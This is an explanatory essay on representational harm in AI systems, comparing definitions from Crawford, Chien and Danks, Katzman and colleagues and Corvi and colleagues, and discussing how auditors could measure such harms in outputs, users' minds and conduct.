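# Representational harm in AI systems, and how to measure it beyond visible behaviour

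## Harms of allocation and harms of representation

Representational harm comes from how a system portrays, or fails to portray, a social group or its members. Researchers who study fairness in AI contrast it with allocative harm, in which a system denies a person or group a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, distinguish the two with a lending example. An algorithm rates an applicant as a credit risk but still suitable for a loan. She gets the loan, so she suffers no allocative harm, but she may suffer representational harm if the rating wrongly leads her to think badly of herself. A bank that audited only its approvals and refusals would not detect this harm.

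Many researchers add quality-of-service harm, which arises when a system works worse for some groups than for others. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks on algorithmic harm and gives speech recognition as an example. One study it cites found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People whose speech is often transcribed wrongly change how they talk so that they can use the product. If the product transcribes video job applications, the same errors can also lose them a job, which is an allocative harm.

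### Where the distinction comes from

*The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, distinguishes harms of allocation from harms of representation. Crawford presented the distinction the same year in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias [Corrected]* quotes her definitions. A system causes allocative harm when it "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as in her hypothetical case of a bank's AI that keeps refusing mortgages to women. It causes representational harm when it helps to "reinforce the subordination of some groups" because of their identity, such as race or gender, even if no one is denied a resource. One of her examples was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas.

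Crawford also contrasted how the two harms occur over time, according to Packt Hub's notes on the talk. Harms of allocation are immediate and discrete. For example, a bank approves or refuses an application at a particular moment, and an auditor can count the decisions. Harms of representation affect attitudes and beliefs over a long time, with diffuse effects that are hard to formalise or track.

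That difference has shaped which harms people worry about. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, write that we hear most about allocative harm because it is measurable and more widely recognised as harm. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, call research on representational fairness "a relative backwater".

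Language technology is a partial exception, because much of its research on bias addresses representation, though often with a muddled purpose. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) classified 146 papers on bias in software that processes human language. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Fifty gave stereotyping as a motivation, and 58 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About 16% of the papers named both an immediate representational harm and a distant allocative one, such as skewed résumé screening. Many of these used the imagined later effect to justify the work without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as harmful in its own right, because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place even when no decision follows.

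According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford argued that the biases behind representational harm are at the root of all allocative harm. Her example came from Latanya Sweeney's 2013 report on search advertising, which found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up applicants might see those advertisements and reject Black candidates. This is plausible, though the employer's reaction is conjecture.

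Not every harm of allocation seems to involve a harm of representation. Suresh and Guttag imagine a model that misses heart attacks more often in women than in men because its training records include too few women. Those women miss out on treatment even though nobody has portrayed them badly. One could call the lack of data a failure to represent women, but "represent" would then refer to sampling rather than portrayal.

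### Six kinds of representational harm

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the five types of representational harm from Crawford's keynote: stereotyping, under-representation, denigration, recognition and ex-nomination. Recognition here means a system's failure to recognise some people, as when a camera cannot detect a dark-skinned face. Ex-nomination means that a dominant group goes unnamed because it is treated as the norm, so people say "female politician" but rarely "male politician".

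Later lists have regrouped these. The six types below follow Shelby and colleagues. The examples of the wedding clothes and the suffragists come from *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of software that attaches descriptive tags to photographs.

| Type | What the system does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyping | Gives an oversimplified picture of a group that props up a social hierarchy | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returns pictures of Black women |
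| Demeaning | Presents a group as lower in status | A tagger labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" |
| Erasure | Leaves out a group, or things that belong to its identity | A search for "lesbian wedding" returns straight weddings |
| Alienation | Fails to acknowledge someone's membership of a group, so that the person feels cut off | A tagger labels a march of women suffragists "people", "walking" and "street" |
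| Reification | Treats a social category as a fact of nature | A gender classifier compares each face with a template of male and female features |
| Denial of self-identification | Puts people into a category without their knowledge or consent | An app sorts a non-binary user into one of two genders |

These types overlap, so anyone comparing two measurements should check how each team defined them. Katzman and colleagues classify the suffragists example as erasure. Shelby and colleagues treat alienation as a separate type and define it partly by a feeling of disconnection, so an auditor who has only the tags can suspect alienation but cannot establish it. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators in the Global South, describes a participant from Karnataka, in southern India, who found that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. The study counts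 this as regional stereotyping, though erasure would fit just as well, since the images left out every other region's weddings. Blodgett and colleagues counted differences in performance as representational harm, while Shelby and colleagues put them under quality of service.

Researchers also disagree about who suffers the harm. For Katzman and colleagues, representational harm concerns the standing of a social group and so affects all its members. They therefore treat denial of self-identification as a harm to individuals, which can cause representational harm when it happens in a pattern. By that standard, the loan applicant's low opinion of herself would not count unless her rating also made some group look bad. Chien and Danks count harms to individuals as well as harms within and between groups.

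The word "stereotype" can refer to a belief or to an output. In psychology, a stereotype is an over-generalised belief about a social group. A stereotyping output is a text or picture that expresses or reinforces such a belief, even if no reader believes it. The content can also be accurate. Some taggers tend to give men tags for their professions and women tags for their looks. Katzman and colleagues regard this pattern as harmful even if every tag is correct, because it suggests that men matter for their work and women for their appearance. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out that stereotyping outputs often look neutral or even kind, which makes them hard for users to spot.

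Stereotype threat, by contrast, is the fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group, and the strain this fear brings. A woman who rejects the stereotype about women and mathematics can still worry that others will take her bad test result as proof of it. Chien and Danks cite research in which girls who believed they were worse at soccer tasks performed worse at them. They also link stereotype threat to stress and low self-esteem among "model minorities", groups whose stereotype is flattering. Psychologists dispute how large and reliable the effect on performance is, so it would be unwise to assume that an output that could trigger the fear has made anyone do worse.

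### Three places to look

An auditor can look for representational harm in a system's output, in people's minds, or in people's conduct and the society around them. Katzman and colleagues describe these as a chain in which outputs affect what people believe and feel about social groups, and this in turn affects those groups' standing in society.

In an example from Chien and Danks, a user asked ChatGPT to name some famous soccer stars. It listed Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Neymar and others, all of them men. The answer was informative but biased, and the user lost no resource or opportunity because of it.

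The output is the easiest part to examine. Without involving any readers, an auditor can ask the question many times, count the women in the answers, and compare the result with a standard for a good list. Choosing the standard is harder than counting, since people will disagree about how many women a fair list of famous players should have.

The next thing to examine is how the list affects its readers. A girl who plays soccer might conclude that the sport offers her no career, feel more stress about succeeding, or become more determined. A boy might unconsciously come to think of soccer as a male sport. The list is the same in every case, so an auditor cannot tell from counting names which of these effects occurred, or whether the reader was affected at all.

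The last effects are on conduct. The girl might give up the sport, and fans might become less willing to pay for women's soccer or to support campaigns for diversity in it. Chien and Danks add that recognition of skill matters to coaches, who decide on team places and access to specialised training. A chat that allocated nothing can therefore lead indirectly to an allocative harm. These effects are visible in principle, but girls leave soccer for many reasons, so it would be very hard to trace one girl's departure to one list.

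Chien and Danks put most of these possibilities as questions and did not test whether any occurred, so the example shows only where harm could arise. Researchers also disagree about which step in the chain is the harm itself. Chien and Danks object that most definitions stop at observable behaviour and leave out changes in thought and feeling. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a rival account, which borrows from speech-act theory and treats the harm as the real-world effect of what a system does with words.

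Measuring representational harm always requires some inference. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) points out that stereotyping, erasure and the other types are theoretical constructs, so researchers have to derive measurements of them from something they can observe.

### Systems that often allocate nothing

For years, the AI systems that caused most concern made predictions used in decisions such as whether to lend, hire or grant parole. Engelmann and Susser argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, shift the concern toward harms of representation, because their main function is to convey meaning. A credit model represents a person only as more or less likely to repay. A chatbot can describe any social group on request, and can describe the same user as a patient, a tenant, a parent or a believer depending on the conversation. It can also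 take on a persona and talk as though it belonged to a group.

Much of this happens far from any formal decision. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) classified conversations from India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Personal use, as opposed to work or coursework, ranged from 55.0% of conversations in Nigeria to 63.7% in Brazil. An earlier report by the US National Bureau of Economic Research and OpenAI, summarised in *Brainrot* (2026), found that practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 78% of worldwide use. A personal chat can still have material consequences, for instance if someone loses a flat because of bad advice. But few of these conversations contain the kind of decision that an audit of loans or job offers would pick up.

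Chien and Danks argue that a product that makes no decisions can still do direct harm, because not all harm is allocative. They think chatbots are especially prone to representational harm, partly because a chatbot tends to give one fluent answer that reflects the majority pattern in its training data, without showing who produced the knowledge behind it. People remember what they see first and are more inclined to believe what they have seen repeatedly. The soccer user asked four follow-up questions about where the names came from, and none of the answers mentioned historical bias in the sport. Many chatbots now link to web pages, which weakens the complaint about missing sources. Links do less to address the problem of the single answer, particularly for users who never click them.

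Language models help allocate resources and opportunities when organisations use them in decisions, and harms of allocation and harms of representation can then share a cause. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite evidence that models used in hiring can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. They attribute such disparities partly to skewed portrayals in the training data, from which a model can learn assumptions about who is qualified, employable or creditworthy.

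## Whether the harm lies in outputs, in conduct or in minds

Auditors have to study different things depending on where researchers think representational harm lies. If a demeaning caption is itself the harm, auditors can measure it by reading captions, but if the harm is a change in readers' beliefs, they have to study readers.

### The case against behaviourist definitions

Chien and Danks began by collecting definitions. They searched Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library, an archive of computer-science papers, for "representational harms" and worked outwards from what they found. They do not claim to have covered the whole literature. Their list draws on 20 papers, 17 of which name stereotyping, and it has nine types of harm:

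- stereotyping
- treating social categories as facts of nature
- inaccurate or skewed portrayal
- demeaning language
- denial of self-identification
- erasure, or excessive exposure
- discrimination, and incitement to hatred or violence
- the "outsider gaze", which portrays a group as outsiders see it
- hierarchy and marginalisation

In their reading, the definition of every type of representational harm except denial of self-identification refers to something observable, either in what individuals do or in society at large. They call such definitions behaviourist, after the school of psychology that confined itself to observable behaviour. They do not explain the exception, but presumably they made it because the person loses a say over who she is, which others cannot observe.

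This criticism is a little unfair to some of the 20 papers. Katzman and colleagues include beliefs and feelings in their account of how outputs affect a group's standing. The criticism applies better to their list of types of harm, since a tag can count as demeaning whether or not it changes anyone's beliefs. Later authors have not settled on one usage. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* includes changed beliefs about a group in its definition but treats psychological damage to the group's members separately. Ziems and colleagues cite Chien and Danks for the view that a model does representational harm when it propagates "negative or skewed representations of social groups", although this defines the harm by outputs, as did the definitions Chien and Danks set out to replace.

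Chien and Danks's main objection is that behavioural effects are "only diagnostic of representational harms, not constitutive of them", meaning that they are evidence of the harm and not the harm itself. If people who use a biased chatbot become more hostile to some group, the hostility might come from a narrower sense of their own options, from stress, from pressure to conform, or from a growing distance between groups. An auditor who records only the hostility cannot tell these causes apart, and they probably call for different remedies. Exposure also doesn't guarantee any effect, because readers reason about what they read and compare it with their own experience.

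They also complain that many definitions describe a correlation and leave readers to assume a cause. If an image search for "doctor" returns mostly men, the results may reflect a profession with more men, help to keep women out of it, or both. The phrase "skewed representation" fits all three cases. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to definitions based on mental states. An auditor who finds low self-esteem among a chatbot's users still has to show that the chatbot lowered it.

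Their remaining objection is that a negative association is not always wrong. A model that links little education with poor creditworthiness may describe the economy correctly, and policymakers could use the information to widen access to credit. If developers removed the link, lenders might approve loans for people who lack the support to repay them.

Engelmann and Susser would accept that a negative association can be harmless, but they stress that an accurate portrayal can do harm. They cite Safiya Noble's analysis of image searches, published in 2013, in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women, roughly matching the US workforce. They argue that such results still strengthen associations that hold women in lower-status work. They therefore see a case for showing more variety than the workforce has, though they also see reasonable arguments against it. So we can't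 tell whether a portrayal harms anyone just from how accurate or unpleasant it is. I don't think this favours locating the harm in mental states rather than behaviour, because a borrower who learns, correctly, that she is a poor risk may also think worse of herself.

### Harm as a change of mind

Chien and Danks define representational harm as a change in people's mental representations (roughly, how they picture themselves and others) that can result in physical, psychological, social or other harm to an individual. The change can be cognitive, as in attention, beliefs, intentions and judgements, or affective, which covers whether something feels good or bad and whether the feeling prompts action. The definition also includes emotional changes, without distinguishing them from affective ones.

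Their examples fall into six types. Three concern individuals, who may consider fewer options (such as a narrower range of careers), feel more stress, or feel more social anxiety. Two others are conflict within a group and conflict between groups. The last is a reduction in healthy or supportive behaviour, as when refugees who have lived through trauma become less likely to seek psychological help.

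The idea has a precedent in political philosophy, in theories about the recognition people owe one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of these theories hold that people depend on feedback from others to form a sense of who they are. On this view, people whom society depicts in a one-sided or negative way find it harder to see themselves and their projects as valuable. The mental-state definition applies this view to portrayals by machines.

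Chien and Danks define a harm as a change that can result in harm, so it is unclear whether a fall in self-esteem is already the harm or only a likely cause of it. They distinguish low self-esteem from the harm that results, such as anxiety or depression. An auditor has to decide whether to measure only self-esteem or to keep following people in case anxiety develops, which could take years.

The other problem is that the list includes conduct, since not seeking help is something people do rather than something they think or feel. This need not defeat the definition, because Chien and Danks accept behaviour as evidence of a change in someone's mind. But then the list should include the mental change, and not seeking help should count as evidence of it.

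### Harm as the entrenchment of a hierarchy

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "harm" sometimes for what a system does, sometimes for the impact of what it does, and sometimes for the wider effects of building or deploying it. To distinguish these meanings, they draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin's argument that to say something is also to do something.

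One of their example sentences, "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing", comes from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset that developers use to train detectors of implicitly toxic language. Suppose a chatbot produces this sentence in a conversation.

1. The locutionary act is the production of those words in that order.
2. The illocutionary act is what the words do as a piece of communication. Here they state something as fact, and what they state denies that a group exists. Corvi and colleagues class this as erasure.
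3. The illocutionary effect follows as a matter of language. The statement presents bisexual people as indistinguishable from others, whether or not anyone believes it.
4. The perlocutionary effects are the real-world results. First-order effects occur as the system generates the sentence, and second-order effects come later.

Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are types of act, so they belong at the second step, while the harm belongs at the fourth. In this account, an output does representational harm when its effects include entrenchment, the further cementing of a harmful social hierarchy, in which some people or groups have more power, status or opportunity than others. Corvi and colleagues treat entrenchment as a first-order effect because they think that portraying the world as if the hierarchy holds is enough to cement it. Changes in belief and hurt feelings are also perlocutionary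 effects, and can come at once or later. A bisexual user might feel hurt on reading the sentence. Another user might not react at the time, but a month later refuse to believe a friend who comes out as bisexual.

Corvi and colleagues describe five mechanisms by which language entrenches a hierarchy:

- Activating a hierarchy means bringing it to the foreground, for instance by mentioning a group within it.
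- Asserting it means presenting the ranking as right, as in a claim that straight people are superior to gay people.
- Justifying it means giving a reason for the ranking, such as that gay people are weird.
- Enforcing it means encouraging people to act on it, for example by saying that gay people do not belong in some place.
- Restructuring it means trying to change which groups it contains or what follows from it. The sentence about bisexuality does this by denying that one of the groups exists.

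Entrenchment requires activation plus at least one of the others. A question about where the local gay community meets activates the hierarchy of sexual orientations without entrenching it, and so does a warning that gay people may face discrimination at work. The distinction is useful to an auditor because a filter that flagged every mention of a group would flag the warning along with the insults.

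The same scheme covers allocative harm. There an output enacts a hierarchy, by distributing resources or opportunities along its lines, instead of entrenching it.

Austin's theory needs one change before it applies to chatbots. Philosophers often explain what an utterance does by what its speaker intends. Corvi and colleagues deny that language models intend anything, so they rely instead on uptake, the process by which a human hearer takes words as a statement, a request or a threat. A chatbot's sentence can count as a denial because people who know the conventions of English will take it as one.

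### Three taxonomies on one map

Corvi and colleagues use these distinctions to compare three earlier lists of representational harms: those by Chien and Danks, by Katzman and colleagues, and in Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 doctoral thesis.

| List | Acts (what the output does) | Illocutionary effects (what follows in language) | Perlocutionary effects (what follows in the world) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
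| Chien and Danks | None | None | Changes in how people understand their identity, in stress, and in feelings about identity and relationships |
| Blodgett's thesis | Stereotyping, denigration and stigmatisation, erasure, alienation | None | Less participation in public life, worse quality of service |
| Katzman and colleagues | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasure | Reification, denial of self-identification | None |

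Some of the disagreement over alienation is about where the harm lies. Blodgett defines alienation as denying that a social category matters, which makes it a form of erasure that an auditor can look for in outputs. If alienation is instead a feeling of disconnection, it is an effect on people. The tags on the suffragists' march could count as alienation in Blodgett's sense even if no woman who sees them feels left out. Reduced participation in public life is a change in what people do, which Corvi and colleagues say cannot be detected from outputs alone. They suggest studying people's behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

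Katzman and colleagues hold that denying people self-identification can lead to stereotyping, erasure and other representational harms. Corvi and colleagues reverse this claim. They reply that the denial results from the act of characterising someone as a member of a group, and so cannot lead to that act. I think the two teams are partly addressing different things, because the reply concerns a single output and the original claim was about patterns. An app that sorts thousands of faces into two genders could well strengthen the belief that gender shows in a face, even if each denial results from a single act of sorting.

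The "None" in the last column for Katzman and colleagues could also mislead. Their list of types covers outputs and what follows from them in language, but under their general definition, taggers do representational harm by helping to reproduce harmful social hierarchies, which is already close to entrenchment.

Corvi and colleagues describe the list by Chien and Danks as a complement to their own, because it deals with impacts and theirs deals with acts. This understates the disagreement between the two groups about which impact is the harm. Corvi and colleagues class another of their examples, "Sally is terrible at math", as a harm of individual characterisation. They do not count it as a representational harm of the kind that concerns fairness, because nothing in the sentence connects Sally's ability with her gender, or even shows that Sally is human. But if a woman called Sally reads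 it in a chatbot's feedback and gives up on mathematics, Chien and Danks would clearly count this as representational harm. By Chien and Danks's definition, a reader who is unaffected by the sentence about bisexuality shows no harm, while for Corvi and colleagues the harm occurred before the reader reacted.

### Whose behaviour?

"Behaviourist" is an awkward label for the nine types, because they include a system's output (a demeaning caption), human conduct (a violent attack) and a condition of society (marginalisation). Chien and Danks describe all nine as effects of changed minds. This is plausible for the attack but does not fit the caption, which exists before anyone reads it and may be what changes the reader's mind, which would make it a cause of the harm rather than a symptom.

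The distinction makes no difference to their argument about the definition, since neither a caption nor an attack is a change in someone's mind. It matters a good deal for measurement, because a developer can count captions before releasing a product but can observe users' conduct only once there are users. Corvi and colleagues add to the risk of confusion by calling outputs "system behaviours". Readers who come across a "behavioural measure" of representational harm should check whether it measured the system's behaviour or the users'.

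### Harms to people who lose an unfair advantage

Defining representational harm by people's mental states may count too much as harm. Engelmann and Susser use an extreme example from the literature on recognition, in which white supremacists complain that living alongside other races damages their self-esteem. The damage might be real, and a questionnaire might detect it, but nobody owes them a remedy.

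A milder version of this appears in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied how people react to mistakes in image search. Certain mistakes that went against a gender stereotype caused more subjective harm to men, possibly because the men felt their masculinity was threatened. The team concluded that "harm cannot be the sole guide" when developers decide what to fix.

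Even Chien and Danks's longer lists of mental phenomena contain some doubtful entries, such as the perception of injustice. If a chatbot's answer makes a woman notice that her profession used to shut women out, she may feel worse, but she has learned something true and may be glad to know it. However, Chien and Danks claim only that measures of these phenomena may correlate with harm, not that every instance is harmful.

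Chien and Danks reply to the general worry by judging gains and losses against a moral baseline, the just state of affairs, rather than against the status quo. Suppose a model stops portraying computer scientists as exclusively white or Asian men. Some men may become less likely to picture themselves in the field. Compared with today, they lose an advantage, but one that came from biased history and that they had no right to keep. Chien and Danks conclude that taking it away may be permissible.

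This seems right to me as ethics, but a reported score on a psychological scale shows only how much people's feelings changed. Someone has to argue separately how much of that change was unjust. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, warn that research on algorithms conflates harms and wrongs. In the usual philosophical sense, a harm makes someone worse off and a wrong denies someone what they are owed, so the men in the example may be harmed without being wronged.

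Engelmann and Susser bring in the moral judgement earlier. They adopt the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", by which a just society lets all its adult members deal with one another as peers. A portrayal is unjust if it undermines this equal standing. The white supremacists' complaint fails because satisfying it would subordinate other people, so nobody has to count their hurt feelings as harm and then find a reason to disregard them. However, an auditor must settle a contested political question before calling anything a harm, and two auditors with different politics may disagree about what they are measuring.

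### Demeaning outputs that upset nobody

The opposite worry is that defining the harm by mental states leaves some cases out. A chatbot might tell a user a demeaning joke about an ethnic group he already despises, without any member of the group ever seeing it. If the joke leaves his beliefs and feelings unchanged, there is no mental change to measure, but many people would still say that something bad had happened.

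Philosophers have had a similar argument about hate speech. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, Rae Langton distinguished the "appalling psychological effects" of hate speech from what a speaker does "just in the saying" of the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* entry groups definitions along similar lines, by whether they rest on harm, content, the intrinsic properties of the words, or dignity. A definition based on content or dignity could cover the chatbot's joke, but one based on harmful consequences probably could not.

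Fraser, in *Rethinking Recognition*, makes a related criticism of the psychological approach to recognition. She credits it with insight into the psychological effects of racism and sexism, but thinks it encourages people to treat group identities as fixed and draws attention away from economic injustice. She focuses instead on social status. One of her examples, which Engelmann and Susser repeat, is a Black banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi. He has money but lacks the standing that would make drivers stop for him, and he lacks it whether or not he feels humiliated.

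Chien and Danks can partly answer this because their definition covers beliefs, attention and intentions as well as distress. A joke that hardens the user's contempt therefore counts as harmful even if it amuses him. The problem remains only where nobody is upset and nobody's attitudes change. In those cases, they could say that the output is a wrong but not a harm, and a developer could block it for that reason.

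That answer leaves auditors with a practical problem, because people who have heard an insult many times may react to it less. A system that demeans a group in front of such people could score better on a before-and-after test than one that does the same in front of people who have never heard the insult. An auditor who relied on that test alone would credit the system for its users' past exposure to prejudice.

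Small effects make the problem worse. Fumagalli, in *Propositional attitudes, harm and public hate speech situations*, questions whether an episode of public hate speech causes a discrete and traceable change in anyone's beliefs or other attitudes. He is sceptical that speech can harm at all. Even if it can, a single chatbot answer will probably change very little in most cases. Chien and Danks accept that some harms may take years of follow-up to detect, and would then be hard to attribute to particular conversations. Finding no change after one conversation is therefore weak evidence that a thousand conversations would cause none.

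### Whether anyone can check entrenchment

Defining representational harm as the entrenchment of social hierarchies easily covers the joke, since the joke demeans a group whatever its audience feels. But entrenchment is hard to detect, because nobody can observe a single chatbot sentence making a hierarchy slightly stronger.

The trouble comes partly from the definitions. Corvi and colleagues say that perlocutionary effects can't always be predicted from an utterance, yet they define stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as acts whose effects include entrenchment. Once an annotator decides that a sentence is an act of erasure, entrenchment follows by definition, and no observation could show that it didn't happen. This looks like the gap that Chien and Danks complained about, where a definition assumes the causal link from output to society.

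A language model generated the sentences in ToxiGen so that developers could train software to detect others like them. Whether the model entrenched a hierarchy when it produced the sentence about bisexuality depends on whether that requires a human audience. If reproducing a harmful picture of the world is enough, it did, even if software was the only immediate reader. If meaning depends on a human hearer's uptake, the model could not have entrenched anything before a person read the sentence, and a researcher who read it as an example of toxic language may not have taken it as a denial of anything. Corvi and colleagues make both claims, about reproduction and about uptake, and I do not see how to combine them without saying more about who the audience must be.

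One of two ways to defend the account is to say that a hierarchy partly consists of the portrayals that express it, as a fashion consists of people wearing certain clothes. Each new portrayal then adds to the hierarchy by existing, and there is no further effect to look for. This defence is coherent, but for practical purposes it puts the harm back in the output.

The other is to treat entrenchment as a claim about large numbers of outputs. One sentence makes no detectable difference to the standing of bisexual people, but millions might, and researchers could in principle test this by following people with different levels of exposure over a long period. Saying that a particular sentence entrenches a hierarchy would then be a prediction about the combined effect of many sentences like it. I find this version more attractive because evidence could show it to be false.

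Corvi and colleagues could also point out that they aimed to produce a systematised concept, an explicit definition precise enough to build a measurement on, and that testing the measurements is a separate job. By that standard they have made some progress, because two annotators are more likely to agree on whether a sentence denies that a group exists than on whether it is "harmful". The team expects its definitions to reduce disagreement between annotators, but did not run an annotation study to find out.

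### What each definition obliges one to measure

Suppose a company finds that its chatbot sometimes produces the sentence about bisexuality and wants to know how much representational harm the chatbot does.

If the output itself is the harm, the company can measure it without studying readers. It needs a sample of outputs, a rule for what counts as erasure, and a count of how often erasure occurs and in response to which prompts. The company cannot infer the outputs' effects from the resulting rate of erasure.

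If the harm is in people's conduct, the company has to find out whether users treat bisexual people differently, for example by excluding them or refusing to believe them. It has to compare users with similar people who did not see such outputs, since users may have behaved that way already. Even a clear difference would not show what had changed in users' thinking.

Under the mental-state definition, the company has to measure what users believe and feel, again with a comparison group and preferably both before and after they use the chatbot. It should analyse bisexual users separately, because a sentence that only misinforms other users may distress them. It also has to say which changes it regards as harmful and against what baseline, ideally before it sees the data, so that it can't choose whichever definition makes the product look better. Where it cannot question users, it can look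 at their behaviour instead, as long as it treats this as indirect evidence that their beliefs or feelings have changed.

Measuring entrenchment takes two steps. Annotators first identify the group, the hierarchy and the act in each output. Then, unless the company defines such outputs as entrenching, it needs evidence that exposure to many of them lowers the group's standing. Few companies could gather that evidence on their own. A company that has completed only the first step should report how many outputs were of a kind that researchers expect to entrench a hierarchy, and should not say that it has measured entrenchment.

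If the harm is a loss of equal standing, measurement can help people judge whether it has occurred but cannot settle the question. Fraser holds that no metric can calculate parity of participation, and Engelmann and Susser agree that people have to debate it in public. The company could bring its counts and surveys to that debate, along with bisexual people's own accounts of how the portrayals affect them.

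The choice between these definitions depends partly on the purpose of the measurement. One commentator, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on hate speech, argues that a definition must be justified by whether it achieves the results its users want. A developer deciding which outputs to block before launch can use a definition based on outputs, because only outputs are available at that stage. A school that wants to know whether a tutoring chatbot discourages girls from physics will have to study how the girls' attitudes change.

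## Deciding what to measure, in whom and at what scale

A team that wants to measure how a chatbot affects its users' beliefs or feelings will find little earlier work to copy. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 published measures of how well AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. Only 104 concerned representational harm. Most of these applied to a model or its outputs, some to training data, and none to the interaction between users and outputs. The paper also found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. Its database search ended in August 2023, so newer measures may have filled some of the gap.

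Developers' own reports are not much help either. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 of these reports, published at model release, and found that coverage of bias was sparse and declining. Outside evaluators covered bias more thoroughly. But the study deliberately excluded evaluations of effects on people and society, so its counts do not show how often anyone studies users.

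### From a loose idea to a measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, proposed a shared framework for doing this in political science. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapted it to AI. It has four levels, which they illustrate with text that demeans social groups:

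1. The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition. A team might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list the linguistic patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. An output's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it.
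3. The measurement instrument puts the definition to work. Here it consists of annotators, written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a rule for adding up the counts.
4. The measurements are the scores that annotators produce when they apply the guidelines to a sample of outputs.

In practice a team will go back and forth between these levels. For instance, if a pilot shows that a pattern is too expensive to annotate, the team may have to change the definition.

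Adcock and Collier distinguish disputes about a concept from disputes about its measurement. Suppose a team reports that its chatbot rarely demeans people with disabilities. One critic says that the annotators missed some insults. Another says that calling disabled people "inspirational" is also demeaning, and that the team's definition left it out. Training the annotators better would address only the first complaint. If the definition is written down, even people who know nothing about machine learning can make the second kind of complaint before anyone has paid for annotation.

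Teams often skip defining what they want to measure. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used sets of test sentences about stereotypes. Their creators described stereotypes only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build the sets had to decide for themselves whether, say, a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype.

A team also has to say what it is sampling. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI*, suggest writing every measurement task in the form "measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population". Their example is the prevalence of stereotyping in a search chatbot's responses during typical use. A sample taken from sessions in which testers were trying to provoke the chatbot would greatly overestimate that prevalence.

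### Choosing among six harms

Chien and Danks's six types are a reasonable set to choose from when measuring harms in people's minds. They chose types for which psychologists already have measures, and say the list is incomplete. The examples in the middle column are theirs. The questions in the right column adapt the types to their conversation about soccer stars, in which ChatGPT named only men.

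| Harm | Example | Question about the soccer list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer options considered | Men avoid nursing because people question their competence and masculinity | Do fewer girls think of soccer as something they could do? |
| Stress | Students wear themselves out trying to defy a racial stereotype | Do girls who play feel more pressure to prove themselves? |
| Social anxiety | People avoid situations in which they might confirm a stereotype | Do girls avoid playing in front of boys? |
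| Conflict within a group | Members react angrily to someone who breaks the group's norms, and she feels rejected | Do girls who play feel less accepted by other girls? |
| Conflict between groups | Contempt leads one group to avoid or disregard another | Do male fans become more dismissive of women's teams? |
| Less help-seeking | Refugees who have lived through trauma do not use psychological services | Do injured or unhappy players become less willing to ask for support? |

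Each extra outcome a team measures adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team tests six unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the chatbot affects none of them, the team still has about a 26% chance of finding at least one "effect". It should name one main outcome in advance and treat the other five as exploratory.

Practical considerations can distort the choice of what to measure. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate language-model systems professionally. Some said they gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to fix. That is understandable when time is short, but a team that always works this way won't learn whether the harms it can't fix are serious enough to justify withdrawing the product.

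### Who has to take part

Chien and Danks want psychologists and social scientists to help choose which harm to measure, because these experts know the existing measures and where they work. They also want members of the affected communities to take part. Researchers can often spot a possible allocative harm, such as a refused loan, without much outside help. A change in how people see themselves is harder to anticipate from outside, and a questionnaire that seems clear to its designers may confuse the people answering it.

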